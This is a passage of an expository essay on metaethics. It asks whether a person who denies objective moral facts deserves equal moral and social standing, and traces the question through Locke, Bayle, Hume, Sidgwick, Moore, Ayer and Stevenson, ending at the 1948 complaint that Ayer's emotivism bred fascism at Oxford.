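# Does Moral Standing Depend on Moral Realism?

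## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Much of it concerns moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true and that their truth does not depend on what anyone thinks or feels. Moral anti-realists deny this, in several incompatible ways. Many of them object to cruelty as strongly as anyone else, and their critics have long asked whether they are entitled to object and whether it is wise to rely on people who hold anti-realist views.

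Suppose two neighbours see a man beating a dog. Both are horrified and want to stop him. One is a moral realist, who thinks the dog's suffering is bad and would be bad even if nobody minded it. The other is a moral subjectivist, who agrees that it is bad but thinks somebody's attitudes, including his own, make it bad. They could stop the man together without ever discovering this difference. The question is whether the subjectivist must also accept that there are objective moral facts, and whether the realist may think less of him if he refuses.

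### What each position makes of one sentence

A realist thinks "the dog's suffering is bad" reports a fact, one that would remain true even if everyone on the street enjoyed watching it. Philosophers call such a truth stance-independent, meaning that it holds regardless of anyone's attitudes, beliefs or agreements.

Some philosophers use "realism" less strictly. According to Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Realism, Moral*, realists hold that people who call cruelty wrong purport to report a fact, and that some such reports are true. The subjectivist neighbour could accept both claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* calls this weaker view minimal realism and contrasts it with robust realism, which also requires the facts to be objective. In this report, "realism" means robust realism.

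A moral fact can be stance-independent and still depend on minds. A realist can accept, for example, that a dog without a mind could not suffer. On Elizabeth Tropman's proposal, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism, a moral fact about a thing is objective if it does not depend only on somebody's opinion about whether the thing has that moral quality, or only on somebody's feelings about the thing. The onlookers' horror clearly counts as such a feeling. It is harder to say whether the dog's hatred of its own pain does too, and anyone who thinks pain is objectively bad has to answer that question.

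A moral subjectivist thinks the sentence is true but gives a different account of why. In the crudest version, it means "I disapprove of the dog's suffering", so the speaker can be wrong only about his own feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, no professional philosopher endorses this version. A more careful subjectivist appeals to what he would disapprove of if he knew all the facts and had thought them over. He can then make mistakes. For example, he may not mind the suffering of fish today but find that he does after learning more about fish. But his better-informed self and somebody else's may still disagree, with nothing further to settle the matter.

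Moral relativists hold that the sentence is true only relative to the standards of some person or group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) describes subjectivism as the version in which the group is a single individual. It matters whose standards count. If the man comes from a village where beating dogs is ordinary, an agent relativist judges him by the village's standards and may be unable to condemn him. An appraiser relativist uses the standards of whoever is judging, so the neighbours can condemn him wherever he grew up. Someone who believes that duties vary by caste because the universe objectively arranged them that way would be both a relativist and a realist. The relativists relevant here think the standards come from people.

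An expressivist thinks the sentence expresses an attitude and doesn't describe a fact. Emotivism is the early form of this view. Its best-known defender, A. J. Ayer, compared calling theft wrong to saying "Stealing money!!" in a special tone of disapproval. For an expressivist, calling something wrong is like saying "ouch", which expresses pain, while for a subjectivist it is like saying "I am in pain", which reports it. Later expressivists are more ambitious. Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism tries to show that an expressivist is entitled to say nearly everything a realist says, including that the beating would be wrong even if everybody approved of it. If he succeeds, we can no longer identify realists by asking people about a street full of dog-haters, and critics wonder what difference remains between the two views.

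Error theorists agree with realists that moral claims are attempts to state objective facts, but they think all such attempts fail because there are no such facts. They regard "the dog's suffering is bad" roughly as an atheist regards "God loves you". They also reject "beating the dog is permissible", because that is a moral claim too. Their view sounds monstrous partly because, in ordinary talk, "it isn't bad" suggests "it's fine". An error theorist may still detest the beating and rush to stop it.

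For a constructivist, moral truths are whatever follows from the standpoint of an agent who values or reasons. The dog's suffering is bad if someone who values anything, and thinks it through consistently, is committed to objecting to it. Philosophers disagree about how to classify this view. It makes moral truth depend on a standpoint, which robust realists reject, but not on what anyone happens to feel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), John Rawls, who brought the term into moral theory in 1980, offered constructivism as an alternative to both realism and anti-realism. Christine Korsgaard calls her version "procedural realism" because she holds that moral questions have answers, and that they have them because there are correct procedures for reaching them. Her procedure leads from valuing oneself to valuing the capacity for reason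 in everyone, which does not obviously give a dog moral standing without further argument.

Among professional philosophers realism is the majority view. In the latest PhilPapers survey, from 2020, 62% of the 1,719 who answered the question accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. A finer question, with 1,024 respondents, allowed more than one choice:

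| Position | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Naturalist realism (moral facts are natural facts) | 32% |
| Non-naturalism (they are not) | 27% |
| Constructivism | 21% |
| Expressivism | 11% |
| Error theory | 5% |

Expressivists and error theorists together make up at most 16% of respondents, well short of the 26% who chose anti-realism. Many of the self-described anti-realists are probably constructivists or hold a view the survey did not list, such as subjectivism or relativism. The survey polled professional philosophers, who had to decide for themselves how strictly to take the word "realism". What ordinary people believe is harder to establish.

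### Moral status and social standing

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, for example, an animal has moral status if its suffering gives people some reason, however slight, to spare it that suffering for its own sake, whatever follows for anyone else. Kant urged people to avoid cruelty to animals because it might lead them to be cruel to humans. If that were the only reason to avoid it, animals would have no moral status. *Moral Status* similarly requires that obligations rest on the being's own interests, which is why paintings and cars have no moral status even when there are good reasons not to damage them.

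Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, can give the dog's pain its due weight without saying that the man owes the dog anything. Most other philosophers who write about moral status think he does owe the dog something. On their view, the beating is wrong and also wrongs the dog.

Social standing is different from moral status. A person has social standing when others accept her as someone to trust, argue with, hold to account and answer to. The dog has moral status but no social standing. People scold dogs, but nobody asks a dog for its reasons or feels bound to answer its objections. The same is true of babies, and most people give babies the highest moral status, so a lack of social standing is not evidence of low moral status. A company is nearly the reverse case. People bargain with it, sue it and trust it with their savings, but few would say that it matters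 for its own sake.

Suppose the realist decides that the subjectivist is not worth arguing with. She then treats him somewhat more like the dog, as someone to be kind to but not to answer. That may wrong him, but it is a different wrong from beating him, and she has not said that anyone may hurt him. The phrase "moral standing" makes the two wrongs easy to confuse, because philosophers typically use it to mean moral status, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject, while to most people it sounds like a remark about reputation.

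Metaethics also bears differently on moral status and social standing. "The dog has moral status" is a moral claim, so each metaethical position treats it as it treats "the dog's suffering is bad". Strictly speaking, an error theorist must say that neither the dog nor the neighbour has moral status. Social standing is a fact about how people treat one another, which an error theorist can still observe, though whether a person deserves that standing is a moral question.

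### Two axioms that people run together

An axiom is a claim that someone accepts without proof and argues from. It need not be self-evident, although the philosophers Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore thought the basic truths of ethics were. "Suffering is bad" and "there are objective moral facts" could both serve as axioms. The first is a first-order claim, or moral claim proper, while the second is a metaethical claim about what makes moral claims true. People often talk as if rejecting the second were a way of rejecting the first.

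Even if there are objective moral facts and the man is making the dog suffer, it doesn't follow that anyone should stop him. It might be an objective fact that only human suffering matters, or that making a dog obedient justifies any amount of pain, and a realist who believed either could watch with a clear conscience. Realism is not a particular substantive moral view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) points out. Realists, like everyone else, need a moral premise such as "suffering is bad" to get from the dog's pain to a reason for climbing the fence. David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century that no "ought" follows from an "is" without another "ought".

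The opposite inference looks more promising. If suffering is bad, then it is true that suffering is bad, so there is at least one moral truth. This excludes error theory, since error theorists deny that anything is bad. But expressivists can accept it without changing their views if they hold a minimalist account of truth, on which calling a claim true only asserts it again. They object to calling the truth objective. Showing that it is objective requires an argument about what the truth of the claim depends on, and "suffering is bad" does not obviously supply one.

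A third neighbour could start from the claim that suffering is bad, conclude that the man should stop, and tell the other two, when they ask whose side she is on, that she has never made up her mind. She would not be evading the question. In the PhilPapers survey, 38% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards Platonism about abstract objects, the view that things such as numbers really exist, and 42% towards nominalism, the view that they do not. Presumably both groups do arithmetic in the same way. The comparison is imperfect, because people disagree about how to treat dogs more than they disagree about sums, but it shows that one can reason from a claim while leaving open what ultimately makes it true.

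J. L. Mackie, who coined the term "error theory" in 1977, held that anyone who engages in moral talk is committed to objective values. On his view, the third neighbour's claim that suffering is bad already commits her to the other axiom. If he is right about what the claim means, she can't be undecided about objective values without also being undecided about whether suffering is bad. But there is no accepted method for deciding what a concept commits its users to. David Lewis thought that Mackie was right strictly speaking, but that, loosely speaking, something less than Mackie's objective values could still be called values. So if nothing turns out to be bad in the strict sense, she can still call suffering bad in the loose sense and oppose the beating.

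### Four claims inside "must accept"

Someone who insists that the subjectivist must accept objective moral facts could mean any of four things, and the sections below test all four.

The meaning claim is that moral words mean nothing without realism. In this simple form, it is hard to defend. Error theorists think moral claims fail to be true because of what moral words mean, and a subjectivist can state what he means in a sentence. Expressivists have more trouble explaining what moral words mean. "If the dog's suffering is bad, then paying the man to continue is bad" makes sense even from someone who has not yet condemned anything, so "bad" in the if-clause cannot simply express disapproval. Philosophers call this the Frege-Geach problem, and expressivists have worked hard to solve it.

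According to the justification claim, the subjectivist may know what he means but has no good grounds for it. Realism helps less here than one might expect. If a fact holds whatever anyone thinks, everyone could be wrong about it, so the realist still has to explain how she knows she is right about the dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on anti-realism describes a tension between wanting moral facts to be objective and wanting guaranteed access to them. Facts that depend on attitudes can be easy to know. For example, a diamond is worth $1,000 because of what people think it is worth, and one can readily know its price. The realist has a fair reply, that a justification worth having should also hold for the man with the stick, who does not share the neighbours' attitudes. Korsgaard puts the same question to realists, asking how the fact that deception is wrong, if it is simply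 a fact, binds anyone.

The conduct claim predicts that people who do not believe in objective moral facts will behave worse. Only evidence about behaviour can settle this, and before looking at that evidence we have no more reason to be optimistic than pessimistic. If the prediction came true, it would show that belief in objective moral facts is useful, but not that such facts exist. A false belief can be useful too, as when a burglar avoids a house because he wrongly believes it has a guard dog.

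The standing claim is that other people may treat those who reject realism as lesser partners and overrule them without argument. This is a moral claim, and it needs a moral premise of its own. Even if the subjectivist's words are confused and his commitments groundless, it does not follow that the realist may ignore what he says about the dog, just as a court may not ignore a witness because he has a muddled theory of knowledge. A record of bad conduct would be a better reason for distrust, but it would apply to anyone with such a record, including realists. Rawls's constructivism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry presents it, starts from the contrary assumption that nobody has privileged access to moral truth and that everyone has equal standing in reasoning about what to do. A realist can say much the same, because she can believe there is a fact about the dog's suffering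 without supposing that she sees it better than others do.

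## Whether deniers of objective morality could be trusted (1682–1751)

In *Topics*, a handbook on debating from the fourth century BC, Aristotle came close to making the standing claim. He advised readers not to debate questions that would puzzle only people who need punishment or perception instead of argument. He thought that someone who wonders whether snow is white needs to look at some, and that someone who wonders whether to honour the gods and love his parents needs punishment.

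This makes accepting a moral premise a condition of being argued with. Aristotle does not defend the condition there, but he may have thought that a man who grew up without any love for his parents lacks something that no argument will give him. It isn't obvious that punishment will give it to him either. Aristotle was also writing about people who doubt a first-order moral claim. The subjectivist neighbour loves his parents and thinks he ought to; he differs only in thinking that human attitudes make it so. To exclude him as well, one would have to assume that his view of where the duty comes from weakens his commitment to it. John Locke assumed something like this about atheists.

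### Atheists and their promises

Locke, in *A Letter concerning Toleration* (1689), argued that the state should leave most religious opinions alone, but he made an exception for people who deny that God exists. Promises, covenants and oaths hold society together, he wrote, and they "can have no hold upon an atheist". This objection is about trust, and would count against an atheist as a witness, a borrower or a business partner. Locke did not explain it at length, but presumably he thought that atheists lack the believer's expectation that God will punish a broken oath. He added that people who undermine all religion cannot claim toleration in the name of religion, which shows at most that atheists can't plead freedom of worship.

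Atheism is different from moral anti-realism, and many moral realists today are atheists. But one can easily adapt the complaint against atheists to anti-realists by replacing God with objective moral facts and arguing that someone who denies such facts has nothing to hold him to his word.

Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant who had taken refuge in Rotterdam, had already argued the opposite in 1682, in a book nominally about comets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Bayle* (2003), he wanted to show that comets are not signs of God's anger. He argued that each nation would interpret them by its own religion, so a God who sent them would be spreading idolatry. Bayle also rejected as superstitions the beliefs that nobody can live morally without believing in God and that no society can keep the peace without religion. He named atheists famous for their virtue, from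 Epicurus in antiquity to Lucilio Vanini, who died at the stake in 1619 for denying God's existence. Bayle concluded that people act from custom, education and passion, not from religious or moral principles. A society of atheists could therefore be orderly if it brought up its children well, and it might be more peaceful than a Christian one, because religion inflames people against their enemies.

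Bayle's list of virtuous atheists is enough to refute the claim that no atheist can be trusted. It is much weaker evidence about a whole country of ordinary atheists, since the people on it were mostly celebrated philosophers living among believers. Bayle also seems inconsistent in holding that beliefs do not govern conduct but that religious belief makes wars worse. He could consistently reply that religion makes wars worse by stirring up passions, while people go on ignoring its commandments.

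Bayle was defending the conduct of atheists, not the state of their souls. He later allowed, in his *Dictionnaire historique et critique*, that such conduct rested on self-love and that only spiritual motives produce truly good works. This concession hardly matters to someone deciding whether to lend an atheist money.

Locke and Bayle disagreed about an empirical question, which is how much a person's beliefs about the source of his duties affect whether he performs them. Locke thought they matter a great deal, and Bayle thought they matter very little. Neither had evidence beyond examples, and psychologists have only recently begun to test the moral version of the question by experiment.

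Locke sounded much more like Bayle when he wrote about religious dissenters. Some people feared that dissenting congregations bred sedition, and he replied that oppression makes men rebel, whatever their religion. He wrote that people with black hair or grey eyes would become just as dangerous if the state denied them equal rights. He did not ask whether the same might be true of atheists, or offer any evidence that atheists broke their promises. He could have answered that dissenters at least fear God and so can swear a binding oath, but this assumes what Bayle denied.

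### Hume's argument from motivation

David Hume knew Bayle's work well, and in 1737 he told a friend to read some of it as preparation for his own. He agreed that opinions alone do not move people. But he thought morality plainly does move them, and he put the two claims together. Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, which opens the last volume of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), was arguing against philosophers who held that right and wrong are eternal relations, which every rational being can grasp and which bind even God. The core of the argument is short:

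1. Morality influences what people feel and do.
2. Reason alone cannot influence what people feel or do.
3. So moral distinctions do not come from reason alone.

Hume supports the first premise by appealing to common experience. People hold back from acts because they think them unjust, and if morality had no such influence, there would be no point in teaching it. The second premise rests on his account of reason. Reason is the ability to discover truth and falsehood, but a desire is neither true nor false, so it cannot be contrary to reason. A man can use reason to learn that there is fruit on a tree and how to reach it, but if he has no desire for fruit, neither fact will move him to act. If he is wrong about the fruit, we pity him and do not call him wicked.

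Hume then argues that if reason could discover vice, vice would have to be either a relation between things or a matter of fact. To show that it isn't a relation, he describes an oak whose acorn grows into a tree that overtops and kills it. The relations are the same as when a child murders his father, but nobody blames the young oak. To show that it isn't a matter of fact that reason can discover, he asks the reader to examine a wilful murder. We find passions, motives, intentions and thoughts, but no vice until we look into our "own breast" and find a feeling of disapproval. He concludes that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of". The feeling is moral only if it comes from considering a person's character in general, without regard to our own interests, which is how we can respect an enemy's good qualities even when they harm us.

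Hume sounds like a subjectivist when he writes that someone who calls an act vicious means only that he naturally feels blame towards it. Some readers instead see him as an early emotivist, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*. He rejects moral realism on either reading.

A realist has a good reply to the first premise. She can say she knows by reason that the dog's suffering is bad, and that a separate desire to prevent bad things gets her over the fence, just as hunger gets the man up the tree. Morality would then influence conduct only with the help of a desire, and reason could still be its source. To block this reply, Hume needs the stronger premise that moral judgements move people by themselves. That is doubtful, because an exhausted or depressed person can apparently see what he ought to do and feel no inclination to do it. Hume's oak example is not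 very convincing either. He anticipates the objection that trees have no will, and answers that a will is only the cause of the killing and does not change the relations. But a realist may well think that intending to kill the person who raised you is one of the relations that matter.

Hume thought that even if the argument succeeds, it should have "little or no influence on practice". He compared it to the discovery that colours are perceptions in the mind and not qualities of objects, which doesn't stop people who accept it from choosing apples by their colour.

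### The Edinburgh chair

In 1744 and 1745 Hume was a candidate for the chair of moral philosophy at Edinburgh. The Town Council, which made the appointment, had first offered it to Francis Hutcheson, the professor of moral philosophy at Glasgow, who declined, according to the University of Edinburgh's *David Hume's Failed Application for Chair of Moral Philosophy, 1745*. Somebody then circulated a list of alarming passages from the *Treatise*, with a summary in six charges. Five concerned scepticism, God and the soul. The sixth was that Hume was "sapping the Foundations of Morality" by denying that right and wrong differ naturally and essentially, and treating the difference as a product of human conventions. Critics accused A. J. Ayer of something similar two centuries later.

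In *A Letter from a Gentleman to His Friend in Edinburgh* (1745), Hume answered the charges one by one, writing about himself in the third person. He said he wrote it in a single morning, without a copy of the *Treatise* to hand. The Council consulted the ministers of Edinburgh, but 12 of the 15 still voted against him, and he withdrew. The chair went to William Cleghorn, who had been standing in for the previous professor.

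Hutcheson seems to have opposed Hume too. Gill (2023), in *Of Racist Philosophers and Ravens*, quotes the verdict that Hume was a "very unfit person for such an office". The words come from a letter of August 1744 in which Hume wrote, with great surprise, that he had heard Hutcheson shared this opinion, so the evidence is second-hand. If the report was accurate, Hutcheson can hardly have objected simply to basing morality on feeling, because he did so himself. He believed that a benevolent God had given people their moral sense, and this may have been the difference that mattered to him.

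Religion and party politics make the affair a poor test of how people treated moral anti-realists as such. James Fieser, who edited Hume's *Letter from a Gentleman* in 1995, describes a council split between two factions, each with its own candidate. The outgoing professor belonged to the faction opposed to Hume and gave it time to organise by delaying his resignation. William Wishart, the university's Principal and the probable author of the list, wanted the chair for himself. The clergy also suspected Hume of atheism and of sympathy with the Jacobites, who wanted to restore the exiled Stuart kings. We can't tell from the vote how the ministers would have treated a pious believer who traced morality to human feeling, though the Council had offered the job to one.

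### What Hume denied and what he kept

Hume's accusers were right about some of what he denied. He admitted to rejecting the eternal difference between right and wrong as Samuel Clarke and William Wollaston understood it. These English philosophers held that moral truths resemble mathematical ones and that we discover them by reason, without help from feeling. Hume pointed out that Hutcheson also rejected this view, and claimed that all the ancient moralists did too.

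As for the charge about conventions, Hume did call justice an artificial virtue, but he meant that compassion comes to people by instinct, while justice also requires them to think about society's interests and to cooperate. He wrote that sucking is natural to humans and speech is artificial in the same sense. Nobody infers from this that speech is fake or that we could easily do without it, and Hume maintained that no society had ever lacked a sense of justice.

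Hume's reply about promises is less candid. He protested that he had never freed people from their contracts, but he conceded that people living outside any society would be under no actual obligation to keep a promise, even if they somehow learned what a promise was. His accusers had quoted him correctly on this, but they had no right to conclude that promises do not bind people who live in societies, and those were the people Locke was worried about. Elsewhere in the letter, Hume complained that critics should distinguish a man's avowed opinions from "the Inferences which it may please others to draw from them". His demand is fair, and most of the sixth charge does not make that distinction.

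Hume kept nearly all of ordinary morality. In the *Treatise* he calls ingratitude, especially towards parents, the most horrid of crimes. In *Of the General Principles of Morals*, the first section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he wrote that people who deny the reality of moral distinctions are insincere, since nobody could believe that all characters deserve equal affection. He recommended leaving such a person alone until he gets bored and comes round. This is milder than the punishment Aristotle recommended, but it too refuses the person an argument. Hume evidently did not count himself among these people, because he drew moral distinctions as firmly as anyone and disagreed only about their source.

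Whether Hume sapped the foundations of morality depends on what one means by a foundation. If it is whatever makes moral claims true, he replaced eternal relations with human nature. The drawback is that if human beings had been made to enjoy watching cruelty, Hume could not say that they were missing a fact about it, only that we, as we are, condemn them. If a foundation is what keeps people honest, he thought that feeling had always kept them honest, and that philosophers could not remove this feeling by describing it correctly.

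### The sensible knave

In *Conclusion*, the last section of the *Enquiry*, Hume asks whether people who care about their own happiness do best by being moral. He thinks they do, with a possible exception in the case of justice. He describes a "sensible knave", whom feeling does not keep honest. The knave accepts that society needs rules about property and that honesty is usually the best policy. He generally follows the rules, but cheats when he can gain a good deal without anyone noticing. If a friend lends him money without witnesses and then dies, why should he repay heirs who know nothing about the loan?

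Hume's own account of justice makes this case awkward for him. He holds that justice is valuable because the whole system of rules benefits everyone, and he admits that a single just act may, by itself, do more harm than good. The knave agrees with all of this, but he also sees that the system will survive if he keeps the money.

Hume confesses that it will be "a little difficult" to find an answer that would satisfy such a man. If his heart does not rebel at the thought of cheating, he has lost a considerable motive to virtue, and we should expect him to behave accordingly. Hume then lists what the knave risks or gives up. Honest people enjoy peace of mind and can look back on their conduct with satisfaction. Knaves who plan to cheat in moderation tend to get greedy and end up losing their reputations. Even those who are never caught have traded their character for "worthless toys and gewgaws".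 The warning about greed is sound for most knaves, but not for one with good self-control. Hume's other points will persuade only someone who already values his integrity, and the knave doesn't.

Hume can still condemn the knave. Whether the knave is vicious depends on how people feel when they consider his character from a general point of view, and they would disapprove of it, whatever he feels himself. But Hume can't show him that he has a reason to repay the money. The knave also partly confirms Locke's fear, since promises have no hold on him. But Locke's test would not identify him, because he could be a regular churchgoer and hold any view about whether moral facts are objective.

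A realist may not do much better. Even if it is an objective fact that the knave ought to repay the money, he may accept that fact and keep the money anyway. Hume had made this point in the *Treatise*, where he distinguished knowing virtue from conforming the will to it. Philosophers who say that eternal moral truths bind every rational mind must show that grasping those truths necessarily moves a person, which Hume thought no one could prove in advance of experience. Some theories that make morality a matter of truth do worse than his own. Hume took Wollaston to hold that an act is wrong because it tends to give other people false beliefs, and objected that a burglar whom nobody sees would then be innocent.

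A realist can say, as Hume cannot, that the knave has a reason to repay the heirs whether or not he cares about them, and that he is mistaken if he thinks otherwise. This is a serious advantage for anyone who wants the condemnation of the knave to rest on more than other people's feelings. It bears on the justification claim, though, and doesn't make the heirs any more likely to be repaid. Locke's God might, because a man who expects to be punished after death has a motive to pay even if he has no conscience. But that motive is self-interest, and it would work equally well if God had commanded something wicked. It also requires the knave to keep divine punishment in mind when he is tempted by money, and Bayle doubted that even sincere believers do that.

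## From self-evident axioms to emotivism (1874–1960)

Hume could not show the knave any reason to repay his dead friend's heirs. Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher, thought he could do this by reasoning, at least from one point of view. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, he compared the basic truths of ethics to the axioms of mathematics. One of them is that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's, unless there are special grounds to expect more good in one case. Sidgwick added that a rational being ought to aim at good in general, not only a part of it. If both claims are true, the heirs' loss counts against the knave's gain whether or not he cares about them.

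### Sidgwick's tests for an axiom

Sidgwick knew that people can feel certain of things simply because they grew up with them, so he set four conditions for a genuine axiom. Its terms have to be clear and precise. It has to remain self-evident on careful reflection, which should rule out beliefs that come only from habit or deference to authority. It has to be consistent with everything else one finds self-evident. Other competent people have to agree with it.

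Most everyday moral rules fail Sidgwick's tests for self-evidence. Nearly everyone thinks people should keep their promises, but they disagree about whether a promise binds someone who made it because of a lie, or whose circumstances have since changed completely. The axiom about equal good is more precise, and Sidgwick thought it passed.

Sidgwick had more trouble with consistency. He also found it evident that a man may reasonably put his own happiness first, since the difference between himself and everybody else is real. So the knave can decline to take the point of view of the universe, and Sidgwick admitted that he had no argument to make him take it. Rewards and punishments after death would remove the conflict, as they did for Locke, but Sidgwick didn't think ethics could prove they exist.

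The requirement of agreement bears most directly on how to treat dissenters. Sidgwick treats their dissent as evidence, whereas Aristotle would have punished some of them. Suppose the realist neighbour finds some axiom self-evident and a friend denies it. Sidgwick thought that if she has no more reason to suspect a mistake in his mind than in her own, she has to suspend judgement, at least for the time being.

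It is hard to say who counts as competent, though. If denying an axiom is enough to show that someone is incompetent, every axiom passes the test, and if it isn't, hardly any will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Moral Philosophy* reports that, in an 1894 paper for Sidgwick's course, Bertrand Russell refused to rest ethics on axioms partly because no precept with any definite content had won the consent of all moralists. This standard is stricter than Sidgwick's, since some moralists are careless.

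"Suffering is bad" does about as well on this test as any moral claim, although the Stoics denied that pain is an evil. "There are objective moral facts" does much worse, since it is hard to maintain that all the anti-realists in the PhilPapers survey are incompetent. A realist who follows Sidgwick therefore has to argue for her realism rather than use it as an axiom.

### Moore's indefinable good

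G. E. Moore, also at Cambridge, argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that goodness is a simple property that people can recognise but not define. His best-known argument for this is the open question argument. Russell, for example, had proposed that "good" means "what we desire to desire", a definition Moore discussed without naming him. A competent speaker can understand all the words and still wonder whether the things we desire to desire are good. Nobody who understands the words can wonder in the same way whether bachelors are unmarried. So "good" and "what we desire to desire" differ in meaning, and Moore thought the same would happen with any definition of "good" in other terms. He concluded that goodness is not the same as any property that science or common sense describes.

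The last step is weak, because two terms can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H2O" do. Moore may have shown that nobody can settle what is good from the meaning of the word alone, but goodness could still be a natural property.

Moore held that claims about which things are good in themselves are self-evident, by which he meant that they do not rest on any other claim, not that they are true because they seem obvious to him or to everybody. This view is sensible for a realist, since it allows that people can be wrong about what is self-evident, but it leaves people with very little to say to each other when they disagree. Moore asked his readers to imagine two worlds, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and to suppose that nobody would ever see either. He thought it plainly better that the beautiful one should exist. Sidgwick had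 thought it equally plain that beauty has no value apart from anyone's experience of it. Both were careful philosophers who had reflected on the matter, so by Sidgwick's test each should have suspended judgement.

### What Ayer thought "cruelty is wrong" says

A. J. Ayer, who was 24 when he wrote *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), took such clashes as a sign that there was nothing to be right about. He had spent the early months of 1933 with the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who dismissed metaphysics as meaningless. The doctrine he brought back, logical positivism, gave him this argument:

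1. A statement has factual meaning only if it is true by definition or observation could count for or against it.
2. "Cruelty is wrong" is not true by definition, and no observation could count for or against it.
3. So "cruelty is wrong" has no factual meaning, and is neither true nor false.

To defend the second premise, Ayer had to show that the sentence doesn't report something observable, such as people's feelings. If it meant that most people disapprove of cruelty, it would be self-contradictory to say that most people disapprove of something that isn't wrong. If it meant that the speaker disapproves of cruelty, nobody could admit without contradiction that he sometimes approves of what is wrong. Ayer used the same method against defining "right" in terms of happiness. Much of this came from Moore, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two Arguments for Emotivism* points out.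 But Ayer thought Moore's alternative, that people know by intuition what is good, was no better, because what seems certain to one person can seem doubtful to another, and each can only insist that he knows.

So on Ayer's view, someone who says that cruelty is wrong is expressing horror and trying to arouse it in others. Some moral words also work as commands. "It is your duty to tell the truth" is a firm order, while "it is good to tell the truth" is hardly more than a suggestion. Someone who says cruelty is fine isn't stating a truth either, so Ayer's theory supports cruelty no more than kindness, a point his critics sometimes missed.

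The first premise was the most vulnerable. In 1936 Ayer counted a statement as verifiable if it yields an observation when one adds other premises that don't yield it by themselves. But "the number seven is jealous", together with "if the number seven is jealous, grass is green", yields "grass is green". Ayer tightened the rule in 1946, and in 1949 the logician Alonzo Church showed that this did not help. His proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer* reproduces, takes three unrelated observation statements, O1, O2 and O3, and any statement S, however absurd. It combines them into

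(not-O1 and O2) or (O3 and not-S).

If O1 is true, the left half of the compound is false, so O3 follows. That makes the compound directly verifiable by Ayer's new rule. If S is true, the right half is false, so O2 follows. S therefore counts as verifiable too, because it yields an observation when combined with a verifiable premise. The exception is when O2 follows from the compound alone, and in that case not-S is verifiable. Either "Cruelty is wrong" or its denial would therefore count as verifiable, as would any other statement or its denial.

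Emotivism can survive without the verification principle, and Ayer said in 1946 that he would keep it even if positivism failed. He later made clear that he thought moral judgements were unverifiable because they state no facts, which reverses his original argument. He therefore needed another reason to think they state no facts. The best available reason was Hume's argument from motivation, but exhausted or depressed people, who can judge an act right without being moved to do it, are as much a problem for Ayer as for Hume.

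### How emotivists can argue

Moore had objected that if moral judgements only report the speaker's feelings, people can never disagree about them. If one man says thrift is a virtue and another says it is a vice, each is describing himself, and both may be right. Ayer granted that the same difficulty arises for his own view, on which neither man states anything. He responded by denying that people ever argue about values. When they seem to, he thought, they are arguing about facts. The neighbours might tell the man with the stick that the dog is in agony, or that beating won't make it obedient. If he accepts all this and goes on, they may say his moral sense is distorted, but Ayer thought this would be "mere abuse". He challenged anyone who believed that people do argue about values to invent an argument of that kind that did not reduce to one about facts or logic.

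This is a bleak account of social standing, because people can reason only with those who share their values and can only praise or condemn everyone else. It also seems wrong to deny that the neighbours and the man still disagree once they agree on the facts, since they are about to fight.

Charles Stevenson, an American philosopher who developed emotivism independently of Ayer, gave a better account of moral disagreement. In an essay he wrote in 1941, the first in *Facts and Values* (1963), he distinguishes disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two doctors who think an illness has different causes disagree in belief, since they cannot both be right. If two friends want to dine at different restaurants, they cannot both have what they want, so they disagree in attitude. In both cases, neither person is content to leave the other's view as it is. People can also hold opposite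 beliefs about attitudes without having opposite attitudes, for example when they disagree about whether voters will favour a tax. Earlier theories missed this difference when they treated moral judgements as reports about feelings.

Stevenson thought that moral arguments usually involve disagreement in both belief and attitude, but that attitudes determine which facts are relevant and when the argument ends. Suppose a union says that a company ought to pay its workers more. If the company replies that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude to wages now. If the company gives in, the argument ends, even if the two sides still disagree about how much the cost of living has risen. If they agree about every fact but still want different things, neither will feel that the argument is settled. Agreement about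 the facts can resolve a moral dispute only so far as it leads people to share attitudes, and Stevenson saw no guarantee that it would.

This explains how someone who denies objective moral facts can argue about right and wrong, and why he would want to. He wants the man to put down the stick, and he can give the man facts that may change the man's mind. He can also listen, just as the friends in Stevenson's example are normally each willing to change their own preference after hearing the other.

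The account has more trouble separating reasons from other kinds of influence. A false rumour that the dog is worth a fortune might change the man's attitude to beating it, and so might a true report of its pain. Stevenson can say that he disapproves of spreading rumours, but a liar may not share his disapproval. A realist can say that the dog's pain is relevant even if it moves nobody. For Stevenson, relevance depends on what is likely to move the people in the argument, so the pain might not be relevant if everyone on the street hates dogs.

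### The fascists of 1948

In the summer of 1948, a former student signing himself "Oxonian" wrote in the *New Statesman and Nation* that he had found a hotbed of fascism on a three-day visit to Oxford. According to Time's *Truth & Consequences* (1948), he described smart young men with fast cars and camel-hair coats who displayed the books of Oswald Mosley, the British fascist leader, and said at parties that everyone would soon have to be a fascist. He blamed Ayer, whose book had become "almost" a philosophical Bible there. He argued that Ayer, by treating value judgements as nonsense, had left the moral void that fascism needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Ayer identifies the writer as Giles Romilly, a nephew of Winston Churchill who had been at Oxford in the 1930s.

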